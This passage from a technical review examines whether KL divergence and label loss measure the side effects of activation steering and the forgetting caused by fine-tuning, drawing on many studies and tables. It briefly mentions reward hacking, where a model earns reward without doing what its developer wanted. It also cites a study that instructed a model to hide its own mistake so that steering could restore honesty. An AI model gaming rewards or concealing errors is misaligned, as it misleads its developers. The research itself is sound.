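| LLaMA 7B, random direction | 30.5 → 31.2 | +0.03 | 0.02 |
| LLaMA 7B, steered | 30.5 → 42.3 | +0.25 | 0.27 |
| LLaMA 7B, steered using fewer questions | 30.5 → 43.5 | +0.32 | 0.40 |
| Alpaca, steered | 32.5 → 65.1 | +0.36 | 0.61 |
| Vicuna, steered | 51.5 → 74.0 | +0.73 | 1.41 |
| LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned instead | 30.5 → 36.1 | −0.06 | 0.01 |

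For steered LLaMA, the two side-effect scores are fairly close, as the identity implies when the original model is calibrated and the change is mostly unrelated to its errors. For Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA 7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, the KL is nearly double the rise in label loss. Their larger KL values don't explain the gap, because when Li and colleagues used a cruder method to choose where to steer LLaMA, its label loss rose by 1.85 nats with a KL of 1.95.

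Poor calibration on web text is a possible explanation. Before steering, label loss was 0.40 nats higher for Alpaca than for LLaMA, and 0.47 nats higher for Vicuna than for LLaMA. If both models were overconfident on web pages, a push that flattened their predictions would correct some of that overconfidence while also doing damage. Li and colleagues didn't measure calibration, so this is a guess.

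The gap could also come from the direction of the KL. Li and colleagues describe it only as "post- versus pre-intervention", without a formula, so either model could come first. Suppose the original gives one of two tokens a probability of 0.9 and steering lowers it to 0.5. The KL is 0.37 nats with the original first, which is the usual order, and 0.51 with the steered model first. If the original is calibrated, the label loss rises by 0.37, so the reversed KL is 1.4 times the rise. But if the original is overconfident and its favored token is right only 85 percent of the time, the loss rises by 0.26, and the usual KL is also 1.4 times the rise. The close match between 1.85 and 1.95 for LLaMA is weak evidence for the usual order, because the two directions often differ noticeably when the KL is that large.

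The fine-tuned LLaMA changed very little, and its label loss improved. Li and colleagues had alternated its truthfulness training with training on the same web collection they used for the test, so it had already been trained on similar text. They treat lower KL and lower label loss as signs that the model has changed less. That works for KL but not for label loss, since a fall in label loss is also a change.

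### Worse on web pages, better on exam questions

Li and colleagues also tried the directions and settings from TruthfulQA on three other tests. LLaMA's accuracy rose from 35.7 to 40.2 percent on MMLU, from 46.6 to 51.3 percent on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 89.6 to 91.1 percent on TriviaQA. On the last two tests, the model only had to rate the true answer above a plausible false one written by GPT-4.

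Steering made the model worse at predicting web pages and better at choosing correct answers. Both results come from comparisons with labels, but on a web page the "correct" token is whatever the writer put next, even if the sentence repeats a myth. A model that has become less likely to continue a common misconception would score worse there, even though its developer wanted that change. Li and colleagues suggest that steering helped on MMLU partly because its questions resemble TruthfulQA's, though the gain on Natural Questions was about as large in percentage points.

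### More truthful at a distance

*Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues, 2024) extended the method by using more flexible classifiers and averaging activations over several tokens instead of using only the last one. The researchers ran the original and extended methods on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with many combinations of strength and number of heads, and plotted multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA against KL on web text. With the extended method, accuracy peaked at a KL of about 0.5.

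Any change to the outputs makes the KL greater than zero. But this KL was measured on ordinary web pages, where an ideal method would change almost nothing, so the peak suggests that the largest gain in truthfulness with these directions came with a sizable side effect.

KL was also a poor indicator of which version was better. In the main comparison, the original model's accuracy was 33.5 percent. The older version reached 36.4 percent with a KL of 0.40, and the newer one reached 50.2 percent with a KL of 0.43. Label loss rose by 0.12 nats for the older version and 0.32 for the newer one, so the more accurate version was also worse at predicting web text. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the older version stayed closer to the original, with a KL of 0.12 compared with 0.40 for the newer one. But the older version was slightly less accurate than the original, while the newer one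 was 3 points more accurate.

Hoscilowicz and colleagues therefore treat both side-effect scores as a "sanity check". Very large values suggest damage, but the researchers found it difficult to say at what value damage begins.

### Giving every direction the same KL

The strength setting is a poor measure of how much a vector disturbs a model. Li and colleagues used a strength of 20 for both directions, yet the KL was 0.02 for the random direction and 0.27 for the truthful one. Newer studies choose a fixed KL on neutral text and adjust each vector's strength until it reaches that value.

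Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, justify this with the small-step approximation. If s is the score for the target behavior,

KL ≈ ½ α² vᵀFv

effect on s ≈ α vᵀ∇s

Here F is the Fisher matrix for activations instead of weights, and ∇s is the gradient of the target score with respect to the activations. Doubling the steering strength doubles the effect but quadruples the KL divergence.

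In an invented example, vector A at strength 1 raises the target score by 2 with a KL of 0.04, and vector B at the same strength raises it by 1 with a KL of 0.0025. A has twice the effect at equal strength, but B is better under a KL budget of 0.01, because it can run at strength 2 and raise the score by 2, while A is limited to strength 0.5 and raises it by 1.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compares directions in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B under the same KL budget. The direction that best detected true answers from the activations widened the margin between the true answer and the strongest false one by 21 to 64 percent as much as the mean difference did. So the direction that best detects a concept isn't necessarily the best one for steering.

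A budget also allows a control, since steering along a random direction with the same KL shows how much of an effect comes from disturbance alone. Sadeghi and Becker steered the three models towards answering "I don't know" on trivia questions. When a model repeated its wrong answer in at most two of five further samples, steering raised the rate of "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with 1 to 9 points for a random direction. When the model repeated its wrong answer in at least four of the five samples, steering added only 2 to 5 points. Steering also made the models decline 1 to 7 percent of the questions they had answered correctly before.

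Luo and colleagues used stricter controls. They steered Qwen3 14B to resist agreeing with users' mistaken opinions and matched 960 other directions to the same KL. None of 320 random directions had as large an average effect as the real one. For another 320, they swapped the labels in randomly chosen pairs of training examples before averaging. This keeps the construction the same but scrambles the concept. Four of these had a larger average effect than the real direction, but all four pointed mostly the same way as the real one.

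Across 128 questions, steering moved the score by an average of 4.2 in the intended direction, but on at least seven questions it moved the score by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction. The worst results, in the lower tail, were not convincingly better than those from the control directions. Luo and colleagues don't know how reliably their tail test would detect a real difference, so they interpret this result as failing to establish the effect rather than proving it absent.

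Equal KL also means equal disturbance only on the text used to measure it. Sadeghi and Becker measured KL on the next token after 200 Wikipedia sentences, and they warn that the disruption on task prompts could differ. Their budgets were between 0.001 and 0.003 nats, which is near the low end of the noise floor in 16-bit arithmetic. When they recalculated the results for budgets from a quarter of the original size to four times that size, the best steering directions stayed well towards the mean-difference end. Luo and colleagues used a budget of about 0.1 nats over a 16-token span, and they caution that this figure depends on the prompts, the span and the model.

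### When the unsteered model reads the result

Neutral text can't reveal faults that appear only in the steered model's own writing. In Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, the unsteered model therefore scores what the steered model wrote. They gave Llama 3.3 70B instructions to hide a mistake it had made, or to be dismissive towards someone in distress, and used steering to restore honesty or compassion. For a response of T tokens, they compute

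cross-entropy = −(1/T) Σ ln p(token | the text so far)

where p comes from the unsteered model with honest or compassionate instructions. These instructions matter. The literal original is the unsteered model with the malicious instructions, and matching it would mean that steering had failed. As in unlearning, the reference has to be a model that behaves as the developer wants.

If the steered model samples from its full distribution q, the expected score at each position is

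cross-entropy = KL(q ‖ p) + entropy of q

The first term is the divergence with the steered model as its first argument, so the score rises when steering introduces words that the unsteered model would rarely write. The second term shrinks when the steered model becomes monotonous, which can hide a problem. Suppose the unsteered model's own text averages 1.5 nats per token. A steered model that always picks a token to which the unsteered model gives a probability of one half would score only 0.69. By this score, its text would look more natural than the unsteered model's, even though the divergence between the two models is 0.69 nats per token.

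Repetition is especially easy to miss. A language model that has read the same sentence twice tends to assign it a higher probability the next time, so further repeats add little to the cross-entropy. To keep responses of different lengths comparable, Herbster and colleagues compute the score on only the first 50 tokens, which leaves out most repetition and any padding at the end. In long conversations, adding a fixed vector produced the most repetition of their three methods. At high strengths of compassion steering, it also lengthened responses from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

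The score also doesn't measure ability. With the fixed vector for compassion, cross-entropy was lowest near the strength Herbster and colleagues chose. But steering at that strength already lowered results on all three of their general tests, including MMLU. They found these problems because they measured repetition, length and ability separately.

The most careful method steers a token's activations only if they fall on the wrong side of a boundary between good and bad examples, and steers them more strongly the further they are from that boundary. This method preserved the model's ability best. Its honesty score was 62 out of 100, compared with 75 for the fixed vector and 24 without steering, so avoiding side effects also weakened the intended effect.

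### Sixty-seven behaviors

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues measured what else changes when a developer steers one behavior. They listed 67 behaviors, such as conciseness, thoroughness and refusal, and found working steering vectors for 47 to 52 of them in each of three models. They ran each vector at five strengths on up to 96 prompts covering coding, emotional support, borderline-harmful requests and other uses. A separate model rated every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviors.

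On average, steering one behavior caused statistically significant changes in 22 to 33 others, or 33 to 50 percent of the pairs tested. These changes were typically 0.20 to 0.25 points, while steering in random directions moved the ratings by about 0.007 points. In Gemma 3 4B, steering for initiative affected 36 other behaviors, while steering for detecting harmful intent affected 9.

An average KL gives each vector one number, which doesn't show which behaviors changed or whether they became stronger or weaker. Those details matter because two behaviors often don't affect each other in the same way. Steering Gemma 3 4B to be more thorough made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 percent had effects with opposite signs. The angle between steering vectors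 is commonly used to predict such interference, but it can't predict these differences because it is the same whichever behavior is steered.

A single shift, from terse answers to elaborate ones, explained about 64 percent of the variation. Someone may welcome longer explanations in a tutoring program and dislike them in a coding tool, so a person still has to decide which of the listed side effects are harmful.

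These results depend heavily on the judge model. A second judge from another family agreed closely with it, but blind human ratings reproduced its ordering on only four of the fifteen behaviors that Ong and colleagues highlight. Ong and colleagues also trained a predictor on unsteered responses. For the effects it predicted would be largest, it was right about whether the behavior would become stronger or weaker 68 to 78 percent of the time. That could help a developer decide which behaviors to test first.

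### Steering compared with prompting

Prompting is a natural baseline for steering because a developer can often get the same behavior by asking for it. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods in two Gemma 2 models using 15 measures. A judge model rated how clearly each response expressed a target concept on a scale from 0 to 2. They summarized side effects with an equally weighted average of 11 measures of fluency, ability, safety and reliability.

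Every activation-steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects on this average. The strength of steering is easy to adjust, but stronger effects generally came with more damage. A different weighting of the measures could change the comparison, and the methods ranked differently on different measures.

Their results in several languages show how much the choice of test text matters. The table gives changes from the unsteered Gemma 2 2B, both in English and averaged across Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. A-PSR and HyperSteer are learned steering methods. Relevance is a 0-to-2 rating of whether the response addresses the request.

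| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, others | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The intended effect was almost the same in the other languages as in English, but the mean difference and HyperSteer lost more than twice as much relevance in those languages than in English. A developer who tested only in English would have badly underestimated the side effects. Setting a KL budget on English Wikipedia text could lead to the same mistake.

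Weak steering sometimes had the side effect of raising scores on unrelated measures. Reversing the vector removed or reversed those gains, so they didn't come from just any small disturbance to the model. The KL divergence from the original model would be nearly the same for weak steering in either direction.

### What a limit of 0.1 permits

Some studies accept any intervention whose KL stays below a fixed limit. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of directions that control whether a model judges simple statements to be true. They tested side effects by removing these directions from the activations, rather than adding them, and discarded directions with a KL above 0.1 because earlier papers had used that limit. On 200 everyday instructions, the average KL for each of four models was between 0.026 and 0.045. They concluded that the intervention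 doesn't significantly affect unrelated abilities, but they based this on the KL alone, without testing those abilities.

Those values aren't obviously harmless. Helcig and colleagues saw accuracy begin to fall at around 0.01 nats, and the 4-bit Llama 3 8B with a KL of 0.031 changed its top token at 8 percent of positions. The comparison is rough because the texts differ. The averages could also be low despite large changes on a few prompts. The values are low partly because Yu and colleagues penalized KL on instructions from the same collection while searching for the directions.

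A limit of 0.1 is also ambiguous unless the tester says whether it applies to each token or to a whole response. Over 30 tokens, a limit of 0.1 per token allows a total KL of 3 nats, 30 times as much as a limit of 0.1 on the whole response. The limit can reject useful changes too. Li and colleagues' steered LLaMA had a KL of at least 0.27 on web text in their main results, and steering with the same method raised its MMLU score.

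A developer can instead find a suitable limit by raising the steering strength in steps and running the relevant ability tests at each step. The KL at which scores begin to drop is then a meaningful limit for that model, text and vector. It may not hold for another vector, because two vectors can produce the same KL through very different changes.

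## Fine-tuning: does distance from the starting model measure what was lost?

A developer who fine-tunes a model on chemistry questions wants its answers to those questions to change, so a large divergence from the original on chemistry isn't a fault. But the training may also damage abilities unrelated to chemistry, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Developers rarely have tests for everything a model could already do, so it is difficult to measure directly what the model lost in fine-tuning. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that the KL divergence from the original model, measured only on prompts from the new task, predicts how much the model forgot elsewhere. If this holds generally, a developer can estimate the forgetting without testing any old abilities.

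### Predicting forgetting from the new task alone

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and compared supervised fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning (RL). The RL reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and a programming test. The RL versions lost much less performance on these benchmarks than supervised versions with the same accuracy on the new task. The researchers found the same difference when they trained a robot-control model to pick up a can and tested it on opening and closing drawers.

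To look for the cause, they needed far more training runs than would be practical with a language model, so they built a small test called ParityMNIST. They first trained a small network on 500 pictures of clothing and 500 of handwritten digits. For the digits, only parity mattered, so any even digit was a correct answer for a picture of an even digit. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how far its accuracy on clothing fell.

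In this task, very different output distributions can get the same perfect score, much as many wordings of an answer can be correct. Suppose the original network sees a picture of a 4 and gives each even digit a probability of 0.16 and each odd digit 0.04. These two invented modified networks are equally good at parity:

| Modified network | "0" | Each other even digit | Each odd digit | Parity right | KL(original ‖ modified) |
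|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its answers | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.002 | 99% | 0.43 |
| Nearly always answers "0" | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 99% | 2.09 |

Both networks have a label loss of 0.01 nats on parity, but the second has moved almost five times as far from the starting model. One of the supervised versions in the experiment learned from labels of this kind, with 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit.

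Across roughly 500 results for each training method, forgetting followed a single curve when Shenfeld and colleagues plotted it against the KL divergence on the digits. The curve had an R² of 0.96, which means that it accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. They also tried other measures of change:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL, original first | 0.96 |
| KL, modified first | 0.93 |
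| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Activation change | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Weight change, unweighted sum | 0.34 |

Longer or harsher training could produce a correlation like this by increasing both divergence and forgetting, so Shenfeld and colleagues changed the divergence on purpose. For each picture, they calculated the always-correct distribution closest to the original network's, which they call the oracle, by removing the wrong digits and scaling up the rest in proportion. Supervised training on labels drawn from the oracle preserved more accuracy on clothing than RL did. Supervised training on the outputs of an RL-trained network gave about the same results as RL. These experiments are better evidence than the curve because they show that the choice of labels can remove the disadvantage of supervised training.

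In the language models, the R² was lower, at 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the scatter to noise in their estimates and point out that the errors of the fit average zero. But the errors of any ordinary least-squares fit with a constant term average zero, so this doesn't show whether the scatter is noise or something the KL divergence misses.

### Why RL tends to stay close

With a reward of 1 or 0, the simplest form of RL samples answers from the model, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest. The remaining answers follow the model's distribution with the wrong answers removed. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other always-correct distribution is closer to the model, as measured by KL divergence with the new distribution as the first argument. Each round of training therefore moves the model toward the nearest always-correct distribution. Supervised fine-tuning moves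 it toward the dataset's answers, which may be far from anything the model would write.

They also prove that repeating these rounds leads to the closest solution overall, but only if the distributions the model can represent form a set with a convenient shape. Neural networks generally don't meet this condition, as they acknowledge. The proof also uses the reverse of the KL direction that predicted forgetting best. In that best-predicting direction, which puts the original model first, a model that never gives a wrong answer is infinitely far from an original that sometimes does, so the closest such model isn't well defined.

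An experiment on the science questions supports the explanation. Unlike ordinary supervised training, RL also lowers the probability of wrong answers, which could have caused the difference instead. Shenfeld and colleagues tried RL without this feature and SimPO, an offline method that has it. The RL version still forgot little and reached the same accuracy with a smaller divergence, while SimPO behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

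In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with other models and tasks. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU questions, supervised fine-tuning raised its MMLU accuracy by 11.1 points and lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO, an RL method that compares several answers to the same question, raised MMLU accuracy by 14.6 points and left the other tasks almost unchanged. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases. Training on correct answers that the model had written before training began still caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the questions, forgetting was mild or absent.

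However, a model can learn from its own answers and still forget a lot. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied self-distillation in *Denser ≠ Better*. In this method, a copy of the model sees extra information, such as a correct solution, and acts as the teacher. The student writes the answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at every token. After training on mathematics, one self-distilled version scored 56.4 percent on the AIME competition problems, compared with 44.7 for GRPO and 32.7 for the original model. On a set of logic puzzles, though, it fell from 81.6 to 74.5 percent, while GRPO scored 80.8. After the self-distilled model was then trained on science, tool use and programming in turn, its mathematics score fell back to 34.4 percent, while GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

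In this method, the student generates the text and the teacher provides the target at each point. The teacher may favor one line of reasoning or one format even when others are equally correct. Matching the teacher then moves the student away from its original distribution without making its answers more accurate.

### Cases where a larger divergence meant less forgetting

Chen and colleagues also tested the forgetting law. They measured the same KL divergence, with the original model first, on 100 examples from each new task. Across their models, methods and tasks, its correlation with the average loss on other tasks was 0.52, so a straight line would account for about 27 percent of the variation in that loss. Each cell in this table gives the KL divergence, then the loss in percentage points. The new tasks are following instructions, MMLU, and Countdown, a number puzzle.

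| Model and new task | Supervised, own earlier answers | Supervised, larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, instructions | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
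| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

In every row, GRPO has both the smallest divergence and the smallest loss, as the law predicts. But the law does badly between the two supervised versions, because the one with the larger divergence forgot less in four of the six rows.

The size of the divergence also means different things on different tasks. Qwen lost 14.0 points on MMLU with a divergence of 3.0, but only 3.0 points on instructions with a divergence of 25.0. Values in the hundreds are presumably totals over whole answers, so they would depend on answer length. Combining tasks could weaken the overall correlation, but it can't explain the four reversals, because each compares two versions of the same model on the same task. With only 100 examples, some of the closer reversals may be due to chance.

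### Distance on the old tasks

Measuring the divergence on the new task is convenient, but forgetting happens on the old ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, make this connection exact. They let the earlier model write answers to an old task's prompts and measure the average KL divergence per token from the earlier model to the current one. Then

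change in average old-task score ≤ B √(H × KL / 2)

where B is the range of possible scores for an answer and H is the maximum answer length in tokens. If this divergence is zero, the model can't have forgotten anything on that task.

The bound is a weak guarantee in practice. For answers of up to 1,000 tokens scored from 0 to 1, a divergence of 0.001 nats per token allows the score to change by up to 0.71. Yang and colleagues found about that much divergence between two 16-bit runs of the same unmodified model. The bound is useful mainly because it identifies which prompts matter. According to Luo and colleagues, divergence on the new task can substitute for divergence on old tasks only if the two sets of prompts are sufficiently similar.

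The small-step formula shows how distance from the starting model can fail to measure what was lost. In an invented model with two weights, the new task depends mostly on the first weight and the old task mostly on the second. The Fisher information for the first and second weights is 1 and 0.01 on the new task, and 0.1 and 1 on the old task.

| Change to the weights | KL on the new task | KL on the old task |
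|---|---|---|
| First weight by 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Second weight by 0.2 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

The second change looks a hundred times smaller on the new task but is ten times larger on the old one. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) summarize this relationship in a transfer coefficient, which is the largest ratio of the old task's sensitivity to that of the measured inputs, over all the directions in which training moves the weights. If training can move both weights, the coefficient here is 1 / 0.01 = 100, so a measured divergence of 0.001 nats guarantees only that the old-task divergence is at most about 0.1 nats. If training moves only the first weight, the coefficient is 0.1 and the limit drops to about 0.0001 nats. If some change affects the old task but not the measured inputs, the coefficient is infinite, and even a measured divergence of zero puts no limit on the old-task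 divergence.

In the training runs that Kumar and colleagues tracked, the weights took at most about 120 steps to leave the region where the small-step formula is reliable. That may be one reason Fisher-weighted weight change was a much worse predictor of forgetting than KL in ParityMNIST.

### RL on a task that is really new

In the original ParityMNIST experiment, the network had already trained on both tasks before fine-tuning, so RL could reinforce answers it already gave often. Kumar and colleagues used the same two datasets but first trained their network only on clothing. When they then used GRPO to train it on parity, its accuracy on clothing fell from 88.7 to 16.7 percent. So RL doesn't guarantee a small change. If the original model rarely gives the right answers, even the closest successful model may be far from it. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, RL also began to cause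 forgetting as they moved the new target further from the starting point.

Luo and colleagues suspect that this is why earlier studies saw so little forgetting, because the models may have met similar material in pretraining. They built a sequence of five recent tasks that combine pictures and text, including navigation, medical questions and financial charts, and trained Qwen3-VL 4B on them one after another. The table gives average accuracy:

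| Method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| GSPO, another RL method | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 |

RL forgot less than supervised fine-tuning but still forgot a lot. The KL penalty, measured on the current task's prompts, seems to have helped this model. But across the three model sizes that Luo and colleagues tried, it made new tasks harder to learn and didn't reliably improve final accuracy. Their method, CPO, penalizes changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, and it kept divergence on the old tasks much lower than GSPO did. These results are evidence against relying on a KL penalty measured on the new task, but they don't directly test whether divergence on the new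 task predicts forgetting.

### A collapse behind a flat average

Kumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models on only one of these tasks at a time and still found large losses. After GRPO training on medical questions, the 2-billion-parameter model answered 99.8 percent of them correctly, but its score on one of ten other benchmarks had fallen by 67 percent. The worst losses were in reading documents and in CountBenchQA, a test of counting objects in pictures. The models' reasoning was still fluent and well organized, but it no longer matched the picture. Scores in mathematics and science improved in the same runs, so the average over all ten benchmarks hardly changed.

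They therefore report a worst-k curve, which shows the average change over the k benchmarks with the worst results. If four scores change by +25, +15, +5 and −45 percent, their average change is zero, but the worst-1 value is −45 percent and the worst-2 value is −20 percent.

A KL penalty on the training task's prompts did not prevent such losses. With the penalty, the 2-billion-parameter model's score on its worst-affected benchmark still fell by 36 percent after training on medical questions. In Gemma 4 E2B, the worst loss was 53 percent with the penalty and 13 percent for GRPO without it. Most of these results come from one training run per setting, so a difference between two methods on one model may be partly due to chance. The losses were much smaller in four text-only models, so the risk may be greatest for models that combine text and images.

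Keeping a model close to the original on other inputs worked much better. Kumar and colleagues recorded the original's predictions on 1,280 sequences of random tokens and penalized changes to those predictions during training. Their penalty compares the average meaning of the predicted tokens instead of using KL. This held the largest loss on any benchmark to between 0.1 and 9.1 percent across three tasks and three model sizes. Surprisingly, meaningless inputs were enough. To protect unknown abilities, many kinds of change to the model need to affect its predictions on the chosen inputs, but those inputs don't necessarily have to resemble anything a user would write.

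Realistic inputs protected a narrower range of abilities than random tokens did. When Kumar and colleagues used real pictures and questions, a model trained on navigation kept its ability to read text in pictures, which those examples covered, but lost accuracy on diagrams, which they didn't. Across six other benchmarks, the worst loss was 30 percent with real examples and 7 percent with random tokens. They also prove that random inputs can't resolve conflicts between the new task and closely related abilities.

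Wang and colleagues found the largest losses at a similar distance, on tasks neither very close to the training task nor very far from it. Their self-distilled models usually improved on tasks at both extremes. Scores on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, fell after training on each of the four subjects, even though it wasn't the most distant test. A developer who checks only the new task and an obviously unrelated one could therefore miss the abilities most at risk.

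### How much improvement a given KL buys

Developers who use RL often allow only a limited KL divergence from the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues note that developers adopted KL penalties to stabilize training and to limit reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developer wanted. Their paper cites earlier research, including Gao, Schulman and Hilton's work on overoptimizing a reward model.

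A fixed budget buys different amounts of improvement depending on where the model starts. If the original answers a question correctly with probability s and the modified model does so with probability a, the smallest possible KL divergence over whole answers, with the modified model first, is

minimum KL = a ln(a/s) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − s))

If fine-tuning can move a model at most 0.14 nats from its starting point, the probability of a right answer can rise from 50 to 76 percent, but only from 5 to 20 percent. This is another reason to expect large changes when a task is really new.

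Most models use more than the minimum. A theorem by Wang and colleagues divides the total into two parts:

KL(modified ‖ original) = minimum KL + excess KL

The excess is the modified model's divergence from the model closest to the original that has the same success rate. Suppose two models raise their success on a question from 50 to 90 percent, which requires a divergence of at least 0.37 nats from the original. If one has diverged by 0.4 nats and the other by 3.0, the second has an excess of about 2.6 nats. It may have changed its wording, format or way of reasoning, but none of this made it succeed more often. When one model has learned more than another, comparing their excesses is fairer than comparing their total divergences.

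This calculation depends on the reward being right. If the reward model overrates long answers, for example, writing longer answers counts as success, and the formula counts the resulting KL divergence as necessary. Only a separate judgment of the answers can show whether they are better.

### Counting the questions lost and gained

Accuracy on old tests measures loss more directly than any divergence does, but gains can cancel losses in the average, as they do with flips in compressed models. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count losses (newly wrong answers) and gains (newly right ones) separately. They argue that remembering a new fact about one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

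Some of these changes come from guessing on multiple-choice tests. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among k options. For every k − 1 wrong guesses, we would expect one lucky one, so

lucky guesses = (1 − accuracy) / (k − 1)

losses from guessing = lucky guesses before × (1 − accuracy after)

They subtract this second number from the observed share of lost questions and replace a negative result with zero.

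In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. Training raises its accuracy from 70 to 76 percent, with 90 correct answers lost and 150 gained. The 300 wrong answers before training imply about 100 lucky guesses. At the new error rate of 24 percent, 24 of those count as losses from guessing, so the corrected loss is 66. About 600 of the original correct answers were not guesses, and the model has lost 11 percent of them even though its accuracy rose by 6 points. The correction for gains is also 24, which leaves 126. The difference between gains and losses is still 60, because the formula always subtracts the same number from both unless one of them reaches zero.

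The correction can be too small. Suppose a model knows 60 percent of the answers on a four-choice test both before and after training, and guesses the other 40 percent afresh each time. Its accuracy is 70 percent both times. Through guessing, it will get 0.4 × ¼ × ¾ = 7.5 percent of the questions right before training and wrong after, but the formula subtracts only 3 percent, so the other 4.5 percent are counted as forgetting. Real models often repeat the same guess, which makes the error smaller or reverses it. Running the original model twice gives a noise floor without any assumption about how it guesses.

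### What the averages concealed

Harmon and colleagues applied this method to almost 30 combinations of models and training, using 12 benchmarks with close to 100 subject areas. Training a base model to follow instructions generally caused low to moderate forgetting, with larger losses in culture and general knowledge, but substantial gains in mathematics. Training base models to reason step by step gave even larger gains in mathematics and logic, and the largest losses were again in culture. Further pretraining on code or mathematics brought few gains in other subjects to offset its losses. Larger models usually forgot less.

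Averaging a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original didn't reliably help. Harmon and colleagues also saw similar patterns after supervised and RL training on reasoning, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues, who compared the two on the same prompts, did not. Harmon and colleagues studied published models, whose training data also differed, so their results can't isolate the effect of the training method.

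Comparing only the first and last versions of a model can still hide abilities that it gained and then lost during training. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, track the probability of solving each question at several points in training:

net gain = attained gain − unrecovered loss

The attained gain is the rise from the starting value to the best value so far, and the unrecovered loss is the fall from that best value to the current one. A model that solves a problem 20 percent of the time at first, 80 percent at its best and 50 percent at the end has an attained gain of 60 points and an unrecovered loss of 30. Comparing the start with the end would show only a gain of 30 points.

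Shen and colleagues collected successful answers from RL runs and used them for supervised training, once in the order in which the RL model had written them and once in random order. On mathematics problems, Qwen 2.5 3B gave these results, in percentage points:

| Order of the same answers | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original RL order | 15.6 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Random order | 14.0 | 3.6 | 10.4 |

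The model learned slightly more with the RL order but lost over twice as much of what it learned. Unrecovered loss was higher with the RL order in all six combinations of model and subject. As a model improves under RL, the problems it always solves stop providing a training signal, so it no longer practices them and can later lose the ability to solve them. These measures tend to exaggerate both gains and losses because they use the best of several noisy estimates, but this affects both orders.

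### Losing an ability or failing to show it

A model that starts getting a question wrong after fine-tuning may still know the answer. Harmon and colleagues read individual answers and found that some programming models replied to a factual question with code that contained the answer. Others replied to a multiple-choice question with the number printed next to the correct letter instead of the letter itself. The test program marked these answers wrong. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt to show the expected format partly fixed the problem. If the score recovers with such examples, the model has kept the knowledge but become worse at following the format, which is still a loss for users who don't supply examples.

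Divergence on old prompts can't distinguish these cases, because an answer in a new format is far from the original whether or not it is right. It also can't distinguish damage from improvement. After training on all five of Luo and colleagues' tasks, the CPO version of Qwen3-VL 4B averaged 64.3 percent on a set of other benchmarks, compared with 59.5 for the original and 50.9 for the GSPO version. Some of CPO's divergence from the original on those benchmarks must therefore come from better answers. Still, a developer can use unexpectedly high divergence on one kind of prompt, such as questions about documents, to decide where to collect labels and look more closely.

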